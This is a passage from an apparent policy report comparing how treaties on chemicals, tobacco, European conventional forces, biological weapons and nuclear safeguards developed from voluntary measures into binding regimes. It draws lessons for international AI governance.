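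The voluntary procedure had included another kind of asbestos, crocidolite, in its first group of industrial chemicals in 1993. Experts who did not represent their governments advised on additions. When governments made the procedure binding, they kept an expert committee but reserved the final decision for themselves, by consensus. This made the list harder to extend.

### Three decades of resolutions on tobacco

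The World Health Organization (WHO) took up tobacco in 1970. For nearly thirty years its members acted through non-binding resolutions passed at their annual meeting, the World Health Assembly. In 1986 the Assembly deplored the promotion of tobacco, and in 1990 it urged governments to consider restrictions that would eventually end all advertising. According to Luk Joossens in *From public health to international law*, 91 countries had tobacco control laws by 2000, though many of the laws were weak.

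The resolutions recorded growing agreement about what governments should do, but unlike the chemicals code, they did not give countries a joint procedure to operate. They also did not prepare health officials to write a treaty. WHO's constitution had always allowed it to make treaties, but it had never used that power. *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Burci, 2020) describes a complete lack of experience in both WHO's secretariat and national delegations.

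Burci gives more weight to what changed in the 1990s. Tobacco companies had merged into a few multinationals, and freer trade and investment helped them expand in poorer countries, where national laws could do little about smuggling or cross-border marketing. In 1999 a World Bank report found that measures such as higher taxes could both cut smoking and raise government revenue. Gro Harlem Brundtland, who led WHO from 1998, made tobacco control one of her main causes. Taylor and Bettcher report in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* that when the Assembly launched the treaty process in 1999, a record 50 countries, including major tobacco growers and exporters, spoke to pledge support.

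WHO chose the framework model because governments with large tobacco industries would not accept strict duties at once. It first set up a working group in which officials could discuss the elements of a treaty without negotiating. Even so, the first four of the six negotiating sessions produced almost no agreed text. Health ministry officials were reluctant to compromise, and governments that wanted a weak treaty used the deadlock to propose diluted text. The chairman rescued the talks with a draft in 2002, and the Assembly adopted the convention in May 2003. It entered into force in February 2005.

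The chemicals negotiators had a much easier time than the tobacco negotiators. Having a tested procedure to copy must have helped, but they were also asking for less. Under their treaty, governments learn which chemicals are arriving at the border, while the tobacco convention restricts how a powerful industry may sell a legal product.

### One protocol out of eight

In 2000 Joossens set out eight subjects that protocols to the tobacco convention might cover. The parties have since adopted a protocol on only one of them, smuggling. The convention itself dealt with the other seven, in varying detail, and non-binding guidance filled in much of the rest:

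| Subject proposed in 2000 | What the convention says | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and taxes | Parties should take health aims into account in tax policy | Guidelines |
| Smuggling | Parties must act against illicit trade | Protocol, 2012 |
| Duty-free sales | Parties may restrict or ban them | Covered in the tax guidelines |
| Advertising and sponsorship | Parties must ban them, or restrict them if their constitution prevents a ban | Guidelines |
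| Testing and reporting of contents | Parties must regulate testing and disclosure | Partial guidelines |
| Packaging and labelling | Parties must require large health warnings and ban misleading terms | Guidelines |
| Agriculture | Parties should promote other livelihoods for growers | Policy recommendations |
| Cooperation and information | Parties must share research and report regularly | No separate instrument |

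The protocol on cigarette smuggling took almost four years to negotiate, partly because governments wanted to track cigarettes from the factory without depending on tobacco companies to do it. It had been expected to be easy, since almost every government loses tax revenue to smugglers and the quantities were large. Joossens calculated that in 1997 countries exported 1,009 billion cigarettes but imported only 661 billion. Legitimate duty-free sales explained about 45 billion of the difference, and the remaining 300 billion or so, nearly a third of exports, had probably gone to smugglers. The protocol entered into force in September 2018 and had 58 parties by January 2020, compared with 181 for the convention.

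Parties found guidelines easier to agree on. By 2020 they had adopted eight sets, including one on keeping the tobacco industry out of health policy. Guidelines need consensus but not ratification, so they apply to every party as soon as the conference adopts them, though only as advice. Burci argues that they may still count legally as an agreement between the parties on what the treaty means.

The tobacco convention's non-binding guidelines have had some practical effect in arbitration. Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's rules on cigarette packs, which required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of the surface. The tribunal ruled for Uruguay in 2016, relying partly on the convention and its guidelines as evidence that the rules had a sound public health basis. Governments therefore got some of what further protocols might have given them by adding non-binding guidelines to a binding treaty.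 The chemicals regime developed in the opposite order, with voluntary codes first and a treaty later.

### Smoking since the treaty

WHO estimates that about a third of adults used tobacco in 2000 and about a fifth in 2024. Smoking was already falling in richer countries before the convention, so the decline does not show how much the convention contributed.

In 2017 Shannon Gravely and colleagues compared 126 countries on five of the convention's main measures, including taxes, smoke-free public places and advertising bans. For each additional measure a country had adopted at the highest level between 2007 and 2014, its smoking rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points more between 2005 and 2015. This is good evidence that the measures work, although smoking may already be becoming unpopular in countries that adopt strict laws. The study does not show that governments adopted the measures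 because of the treaty.

Steven Hoffman and colleagues tested the treaty's effect more directly in 2019, using data on cigarette consumption in 71 countries from 1970 to 2015. They found no significant change in the worldwide trend after 2003. Compared with a forecast from earlier trends, adults in high-income countries smoked on average over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year, while adults in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. Companies may have shifted their marketing to countries with weaker rules, the problem an international treaty was meant to solve. China's state monopoly also sells more than two-fifths of the world's cigarettes, so China strongly affects any global total.

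The study makes a large worldwide effect in the first decade unlikely. It could easily have missed a slower one, because the convention did not bind anyone until 2005, the parties adopted their first guidelines only in 2007, and many governments took years longer to pass the laws.

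## Military confidence-building: European armies and biological weapons

Governments that suspect each other of planning an attack usually exchange information before they give up weapons. In 1975 European states promised to tell each other about large military exercises. They accepted compulsory inspections in 1986, and in 1990 they signed a treaty under which they destroyed tens of thousands of heavy weapons. The parties to the 1972 ban on biological weapons also agreed in 1986 to exchange information, but forty years later they still have no way of checking whether everyone complies.

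### From Helsinki to Stockholm

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe brought together 35 states: the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania. In August 1975 they signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political commitment without legal force that dealt with borders, trade, human rights and, briefly, armies. They promised to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. On Soviet territory this applied only within 250 kilometres of the European border, and no state had to invite observers. According to a State Department paper released in 2014, the Soviet side answered a proposal for 60 days' notice by suggesting five. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the measures to be voluntary.

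Governments used these measures selectively. Between 1975 and 1986 they announced 72 large manoeuvres and allowed observers at 47, under tight restrictions, according to an article by the retired German colonel Wolfgang Richter for the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the conference. In September 1981, during the crisis over the Solidarity movement in Poland, the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise near the Polish border without stating the number of troops.

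The Final Act also scheduled follow-up meetings. The first, in Belgrade, added no new measures. The second, in Madrid, ended in 1983 with an agreement to hold a separate conference in Stockholm on stronger measures. These would have to be verifiable and cover all of Europe to the Ural Mountains. The Stockholm conference made no progress for its first eighteen months because the Soviet Union wanted declarations of peaceful intent and NATO wanted concrete rules. According to the State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), a strong agreement became likely only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union showed it would accept inspections on its own territory. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that in the last days NATO accepted higher thresholds than it had wanted.

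| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises that states must announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | As in 1986 |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | Optional | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops | As in 1986 |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal | As in 1986, plus visits to check data about units |
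| Yearly data on armed forces | None | None | Location, staffing and major weapons of each brigade or regiment |

The Stockholm rules also barred exercises of more than 40,000 troops unless the host had listed them by November of the previous year. Exercises of more than 75,000 had to be announced a year earlier than that. A government that doubted another's compliance could demand to inspect a specific area. The other government had to reply within 24 hours, admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours, and let them inspect for 48 hours, on the ground or from the air. It could dispute the reasons for the request, but the text published by the OSCE does not allow such a dispute to delay the inspection. Inspectors could not enter military installations, ships or vehicles, and no country had to accept more than one inspection a year from the same state.

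### How notice makes an attack harder to hide

An army planning a surprise attack first has to gather troops near the border, and a military exercise is a good excuse. Warsaw Pact exercises helped prepare the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Egypt used an exercise of its own as cover for its attack across the Suez Canal in 1973. A neighbour who sees troops gathering will usually assume they are training, because they nearly always are.

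Advance notice of exercises makes an attack easier to spot, because other states can rule out the gatherings that were announced. Suppose a region has twenty large peaceful exercises a year, and a 1 in 100 chance each year that somebody prepares an attack. Without any rules, the chance that a particular gathering is an attack is about 0.01/20.01, or 1 in 2,000. If states announce nineteen of the twenty exercises, and an attacker would announce nothing, the chance that an unannounced gathering is an attack rises to 0.01/1.01, or about 1 in 100. If states announce only ten, it is about 1 in 1,000. Patchy notification, like that under the Helsinki rules, therefore gives a much weaker warning than rules that nearly everyone follows.

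An attacker could also falsely announce an exercise, but under the Stockholm rules this would give its neighbours six weeks to prepare and, if the exercise involved more than 17,000 troops, bring their observers into the area. If the attacker announced nothing, other states could demand an inspection, and a refusal would warn them. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explains that no state could mass forces for any purpose without having to account for them promptly. The rules cannot stop an army that is willing to attack without surprise.

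Governments can also keep exercises just below a threshold. Warsaw Pact officers complained that West Germany had reduced some of its divisional exercises in 1987 to between 10,000 and 12,000 troops. If they were right, the rule produced less information than intended, though smaller exercises are also less useful as cover for an attack.

### The 1990 agreements

In November 1990 the same states adopted the Vienna Document, which kept the Stockholm measures and added a yearly exchange of data on forces, weapons plans and military budgets. Under the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990), a government worried by unusual troop movements can demand an explanation, due within 48 hours, and then call a meeting. Later versions lowered the threshold for notice to 9,000 troops.

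Two days after adopting it, the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). Unlike the Helsinki, Stockholm and Vienna documents, this was a legally binding treaty, and it limited the weapons themselves. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) lists its ceilings for the area between the Atlantic and the Urals:

| Weapon | Ceiling for each alliance | Ceiling for any one country |
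|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Only the Soviet Union had enough weapons to exceed the single-country limits. The treaty also set lower ceilings for zones in the centre of Europe, so that neither side could concentrate its forces there. States had 40 months to destroy or convert their excess weapons. Each had to accept inspections at a fifth of its declared units and sites in the first 120 days, and at a tenth in each of the next three years. By the end of the 40 months, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons and carried out some 2,300 inspections, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

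### Osgood's small concessions and Gorbachev's large ones

This sequence appears to fit incrementalism, with a voluntary measure followed by a compulsory one and then a treaty, but most of the progress came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

The failure of an older negotiation suggests how much depended on Soviet policy. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had been discussing troop cuts in central Europe since 1973, but could not agree on how many troops the Pact had there. In December 1985 NATO offered to set that dispute aside and start with small American and Soviet cuts, backed by intensive monitoring. The Pact refused, arguing that the inspections were too intrusive for such a limited deal. The talks closed in February 1989 after sixteen years without a result, according to the Senate committee's chapter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists as *Inspections and Verification*.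 The CFE talks opened the next month and took twenty months.

In between, Gorbachev had made large cuts without waiting for a treaty. In a speech to the United Nations in December 1988, he promised to reduce Soviet forces by 500,000 people, disband six tank divisions stationed in Eastern Europe and remove 10,000 tanks from the European part of the Soviet Union and its allies' territory.

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had recommended something similar in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought two frightened rivals could reverse an arms race the same way they had built it up, by responding to each other's moves. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other has promised anything, and invites a response. The concession should be easy to check and leave the country able to defend itself. If the rival responds, the next step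 can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side resists that move and tries again later.

President Kennedy did roughly this in June 1963 when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. But they had been negotiating about tests for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, so the announcement may have contributed little to the treaty.

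Small concessions also have the same weakness as small first deals in the starting-small model, because even a hostile state can make them without losing much. The political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) argues that a concession builds trust only if a state with aggressive plans would lose too much by making it. When Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, the Reagan administration dismissed the move as propaganda and continued its own tests. Disbanding tank divisions was much harder to dismiss because the Soviet army would have needed them to attack Western Europe.

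The earlier measures still had some influence. In Madrid in 1983, two years before Gorbachev took office, the Soviet Union agreed to extend the rules to the Urals, and the CFE Treaty later covered the same area. The Stockholm rules gave both armies practice with inspections. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and the Senate committee noted reports that the Soviets were admitting inspectors promptly. This practice probably saved time in 1989 and made inspection less alarming to the Soviet military. It is much less likely to have persuaded Gorbachev, who had accepted inspections before any took place under the Stockholm rules.

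The human rights clauses of the Helsinki Final Act may have contributed to the change in Soviet policy itself. Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that these clauses gave dissidents in Eastern Europe a text to hold their governments to, and that the resulting movements helped end communist rule. If Thomas is right, the early agreement mattered a great deal because of promises that Soviet leaders had expected to ignore. The Soviet economy was also failing, which gave any leader a reason to spend less on tanks.

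It is also unclear how much the CFE Treaty changed. *CFE Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, calls its steep Soviet cuts "inconceivable" had the Cold War not been nearly over. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had separately negotiated the departure of Soviet troops, and NATO's aim shifted during the talks from preventing an attack to making the Soviet withdrawal legally binding. Before signing, the Soviet Union also moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty's limits did not apply. In 1990 American officials told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty would require the Soviet Union to destroy some 100,000 weapons, but by 1991 the figure was about 23,000. The treaty's main added benefit was to prevent a later government in Moscow from quietly rebuilding those forces in Europe.

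### The treaty's decline

The CFE Treaty balanced two alliances, one of which dissolved in 1991. As former Warsaw Pact members prepared to join NATO, the treaty's group ceilings made less and less sense. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty with a separate limit for each country. NATO members refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Moldova and Georgia. Russia objected to this condition and complained that the Baltic states, which later joined NATO, had no limits (Giveh and Kimball 2023, *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty*).

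Russia suspended its participation in 2007, which ended its data exchanges and the inspections on its territory. It stopped attending the treaty's consultative meetings in 2015, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023), and formally withdrew on 7 November 2023. NATO replied the same day that its members could not go on observing a treaty that Russia did not, and would suspend it "for as long as necessary". The American suspension took effect a month later, on the legal ground of a fundamental change of circumstances (Sullivan, 2023, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*). Some NATO members said they would keep observing parts of the treaty voluntarily.

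The Vienna Document outlived it. States carried out an average of 90 inspections a year under the document between 1992 and 2012, according to *Vienna Document*, an online encyclopedia article. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedure to ask Russia about the troops gathering on the border. Russia did not answer, and Ukraine called an emergency meeting for 15 February. The invasion began nine days later. Russia's silence served as a warning, as the document's designers had intended, but there had already been clearer warnings from satellite pictures and American intelligence.

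The OSCE, which runs these measures, may now lose its role too. In a December 2026 interview with the state-owned outlet Sputnik, Yulia Zhdanova, head of the Russian delegation to the Vienna talks on military security, questioned whether the OSCE should take part in any future arms control (*Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control*, 2026).

### A ban without inspectors

Until the late 1960s, diplomats discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. Few armies thought these weapons were useful on a battlefield, so governments seemed willing to ban them even without inspections. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme and asked for nothing in return.

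The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins, except in types and quantities that they can justify for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. It created no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022, Russia became the first state to file such a complaint, against the United States over laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its call for an investigation.

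The Soviet Union, one of the three states responsible for keeping the treaty's official records, broke the treaty from the beginning. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how the Soviet Union set up a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, in the early 1970s to develop new weapons under cover of pharmaceutical research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on infected meat.

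Nixon's decision seemed to fit Osgood's idea of a concession in every way except that the Soviet Union could not check it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American programme was continuing in secret.

### Declarations that nobody checked

The parties responded to such suspicions in 1986 by agreeing on confidence-building measures. Each year they would declare their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and they would encourage scientists to publish their work and meet foreign colleagues. In 1991 they added declarations on vaccine factories, national laws, defensive research, and any past weapons programmes. They described these measures as politically binding, but no organisation checks the declarations, and a state that files nothing faces no penalty.

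Participation has risen very slowly. Fewer than twenty states filed a declaration in the first year, 1987. Jozef Goldblat, in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1997), counted 70 of 139 parties that had filed at least once by 1995, and only 11 that had filed every year. About 65 of some 160 parties filed in 2007, and about half did by the early 2020s. Some of the states that don't file have little to declare and few officials to fill in the forms. For many years, most declarations were also closed to the public, so outside scientists could not check them for errors.

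Filing a declaration is weak evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union filed declarations from the first year and listed several of its laboratories, while Biopreparat went on developing weapons. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended in 1994 amid disputes about access, and foreign inspectors never saw the main Russian military laboratories.

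The declarations gave later negotiators a list of the kinds of facility that mattered and forms they could build on. This was a modest version of what the voluntary chemicals procedure had done for the Rotterdam Convention. But failures in the chemicals procedure came to light quickly because the exporter and importer each had a record of the same shipment, whereas a false declaration about a laboratory leaves no such record.

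### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Soviet revelations, many governments wanted real verification. A group of experts examined 21 possible methods in 1992 and 1993, and negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in January 1995. By March 2001 the chairman, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had completed a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare the laboratories and factories most suited to making weapons. A new international organisation would have visited some of them at random, asked about doubtful declarations and investigated suspected breaches.

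On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that the draft would not catch cheats and would put defence research and companies' trade secrets at risk. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the parties had to adjourn their review conference for a year.

The first objection was serious because brewers, vaccine makers and weapons makers can use the same fermenters, and a factory's staff can clean up much of the evidence with a few days' warning. Supporters replied that nobody expected the visits to prove innocence. Declarations and visits would have made cheating riskier and more expensive, and given other governments specific inconsistencies to ask about.

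The second objection had more to do with American interests. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret American projects. In one, officials had built a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do it. The United States considered this defensive research and had left it out of its declarations. The project supported Mahley's first argument by showing how easily a weapons plant could escape notice, but it was also the kind of work that visits might have exposed. American drug companies also lobbied against the visits.

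Other governments besides the United States had not accepted the draft, although many diplomats blamed Washington alone. Iran, China and Pakistan, for example, wanted limits on Western export controls, and Russia wanted definitions that might have narrowed the ban. The protocol might have failed or become much weaker even if the United States had stayed in the negotiations.

### The working group in 2026

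For two decades after 2001, the parties mainly discussed national laws, laboratory safety and responses to outbreaks. In December 2022 they set up a working group to consider stronger measures, with compliance and verification back on the agenda. The convention now has 189 parties but still no independent inspection body (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

At the group's ninth session, in August 2026, delegations made progress on a body to review new science, including how often it would report. They remained divided over export controls on biological materials and equipment, one of the main disputes in 2001. They had five negotiating days left to finish a report covering seven subjects, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December. The Brussels Times'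 *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance, and that AI was making biological weapons easier to obtain. The group's recommendations go to a review conference in 2027, where any party can block them because decisions require consensus.

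### Why the outcomes differed

Gorbachev's change of policy cannot fully explain the difference, because the same government that opened its tank bases to NATO was hiding Biopreparat. Soviet documents that David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) show that Gorbachev knew about the weapons programme by May 1990, six months before signing the CFE Treaty.

One reason is that tanks are much easier to inspect than biological weapons. A tank under the CFE Treaty weighs at least 16.5 tonnes, and analysts can count rows of them in satellite images. A state would need to hide hundreds or thousands of tanks to gain a military advantage, so inspectors did not have to find every one. A biological weapons programme can fit inside an ordinary research institute, and scientists can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample in days or weeks. Even nuclear inspectors have an easier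 task, because the materials they look for are hard to make.

Biological inspection can sometimes work, however. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced germs and toxins for an offensive programme, and in August it admitted that it had put them into weapons. But those inspectors worked in a defeated country under a Security Council mandate, with powers that no government would accept voluntarily.

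The two agreements also differed in what governments would gain and give up. Under the CFE Treaty, the United States expected to destroy no weapons, and the Soviet Union got lower military costs and, through a related deal, a limit of 370,000 on a united Germany's troops. Under the biological protocol, the United States would have opened its laboratories and companies to foreign visitors in return for information it did not trust. Other governments wanted easier access to technology in exchange, which the United States did not want to give.

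Making measures compulsory helped in Europe. Before 1986, when they were voluntary, governments allowed observers at only two-thirds of the large exercises they announced. But a state accepts a compulsory measure only when it is willing to be observed, so the change was partly a result of better relations. Russia's silence in 2022 showed that a state can ignore even a compulsory measure once relations collapse.

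The history of chemical weapons is a rough test of whether governments made a mistake by settling for a weak ban on biological weapons in 1972. They left chemical weapons out of that ban and negotiated for another two decades. The resulting Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has its own inspectorate, which visits both military sites and private factories. Waiting may have helped governments agree on these inspections, but chemical stockpiles are also larger and easier to find than biological ones, and the chemical industry helped design the inspections. During those two decades, no treaty banned possessing chemical weapons, and Iraq used them against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s.

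## Nuclear safeguards: an inspectorate before a treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, eleven years before governments agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose main obligations it now verifies. For years it had almost nothing to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, created its ban and its inspectorate together. The IAEA is the best-known case of building technical capacity before obligations, an idea that also lies behind AI safety institutes and proposals for an international AI agency.

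### The Baruch Plan

Governments first considered setting up a complete system of nuclear control at once. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a new international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. This would have made cheating easier to recognise, because any dangerous plant that the authority did not run would be illegal. No great power could have vetoed the punishment of a violator.

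The plan would take effect in stages, and the two sides disagreed about the order. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only once the control system was working. Within days, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, which the American ambassador in Moscow relayed to Washington (Smith, 1946). On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan got no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

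The Baruch Plan might have failed even if its terms had been fairer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. But the Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence against ambitious first steps between states that do want a deal.

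### An agency with little to do

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan. The nuclear powers would hand over some of their uranium and plutonium to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses and check that nobody turned it into weapons. Eighty-one countries approved the agency's statute in October 1956.

By the time the agency opened, hardly any of this could be done. David Fischer, a South African diplomat, helped draft the statute and then worked for the agency until 1982. In *Looking back*, he recalls that the superpowers were not disarming and that there was a glut of nuclear material, which Eisenhower had expected to be scarce. The agency was also supposed to share technical information, but a UN conference in Geneva had already revealed almost all of it in 1955. The agency had no safeguards (the inspections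 and records that show whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use) and no material to apply them to. It kept busy with technical assistance and promoting radioisotopes.

The agency's board approved its first safeguards agreement in January 1959, for a small Japanese reactor, over strong objections. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) reports that the Soviet Union called safeguards a "spider's web" for trapping developing countries, India distrusted them, and some Western European governments saw them as a threat to Euratom, their own nuclear organisation. The first general rules, in 1961, gave a government at least a week's notice of a routine inspection. The government could also choose the inspectors' airport and route, and have officials accompany them everywhere. The first inspection took place in Norway in 1962.

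These safeguards applied to one reactor or fuel shipment at a time, usually because the supplier insisted on them. The general rules bound a government only if it accepted them in a specific agreement (version reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). A country could therefore let inspectors into an imported reactor while keeping them out of another it built nearby.

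In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly gave safeguards its full support. By 1968 the rules covered almost every type of nuclear plant except those that enrich uranium, and the United States, Britain and Canada could ask the agency to check reactors they had exported.

### From single reactors to whole countries

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states and obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty promises them access to civilian nuclear technology.

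West Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries and worried about industrial espionage, especially because their competitors in nuclear-weapon states would face no compulsory inspections. To win them over, the agency's board adopted a system in 1971 that kept inspections to a minimum. In normal operation, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" in plants that the government had declared. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but in practice it only checked what governments had declared.

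| System | What the state accepts | What inspectors can check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility safeguards, 1961–1968 | Inspection of a particular plant or fuel supply | Material and records at that plant | Everything else in the country |
| Comprehensive safeguards, 1971 | A duty to declare all its nuclear material | Declared material at agreed points | In practice, undeclared plants |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Wider declarations, including fuel research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment | Any building on a nuclear site, and some other places, at short notice | Hidden sites that no information points to |

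The older systems remain in use. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, have safeguards only on particular facilities. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection, as International Information Programs explains.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

Comprehensive safeguards rest on material accounting, in which inspectors compare what a plant should contain with what it does contain. Suppose a factory starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships out 750 kg. According to its records, 250 kg should be left. The staff measure the stock and find 247 kg, so the amount unaccounted for is

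200 + 800 − 750 − 247 = 3 kg.

This does not prove that anyone took plutonium, because some of it sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error. Suppose the combined errors have a standard deviation of 2 kg. If inspectors investigate only discrepancies above 3.3 kg, a factory where nothing was taken will trigger a false alarm about one year in twenty. The 3 kg discrepancy here is just below that threshold. A real loss of 6.6 kg would trigger an alarm 95 per cent of the time. The agency counts 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so inspectors would probably detect a loss of that size from the accounts.

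Larger plants are harder to check. If a factory handles ten times as much plutonium and its measurement errors grow in proportion, it could lose 66 kg, enough for eight bombs, before inspectors have the same 95 per cent chance of noticing. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and more frequent measurements.

The staff might also falsify the stock figure. Suppose the factory keeps its plutonium in 100 identical cans, and the staff have emptied four but recorded them as full. The accounts would still balance. Inspectors who measure ten cans at random have a 35 per cent chance of finding an empty one, and need to measure fifty to raise that to 94 per cent.

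Even perfect measurements would miss plutonium that a government had never declared, because it would appear nowhere in the calculation.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections of its declared reactors. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it also had an extensive secret weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, in buildings close to the reactors inspectors regularly visited. As the starting-small model would predict, Iraq's good record at those reactors had shown very little about its intentions.

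The agency began to look for signs of undeclared work, and soon found some in North Korea. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, but laboratory analysis indicated that it had done so several times. In 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and the agency could not force it to open them. North Korea then announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

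In May 1997 the board approved the model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that does so must report on its nuclear fuel research and on the manufacture and export of sensitive technology, and give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2021). Inspectors can usually visit additional places with 24 hours' notice, and can take samples of dust, soil or water that may contain traces of secret work.

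The agency now plans its inspections around the ways each state might obtain material for a bomb. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), analysts estimate how long each route would take, and inspectors concentrate on the faster routes and those that involve the most sensitive material. By mid-2025 the agency had applied its latest version of this method to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits and other checks in the country stayed the same or fell.

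### What the early start contributed

The agency's record can hardly explain the Soviet change of policy in 1963, because its first inspection had taken place only the year before. Fischer attributes the change to improved relations after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet quarrel with China, whose bomb programme Moscow had helped, and above all fear of West Germany's growing nuclear industry. American leaders were worried too, and in March 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They would have had this interest even without the agency.

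Other countries accepted inspections largely to gain access to technology. By the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, and every agreement required safeguards. Fischer writes that India and its supporters accepted IAEA safeguards only when it became clear that they could not get American civilian technology otherwise. The Non-Proliferation Treaty added to the pressure by forbidding its parties to supply nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards. According to Fischer, this meant the United States could no longer legally fuel Belgian, Italian and West German reactors until those countries had ratified the treaty and accepted full safeguards.

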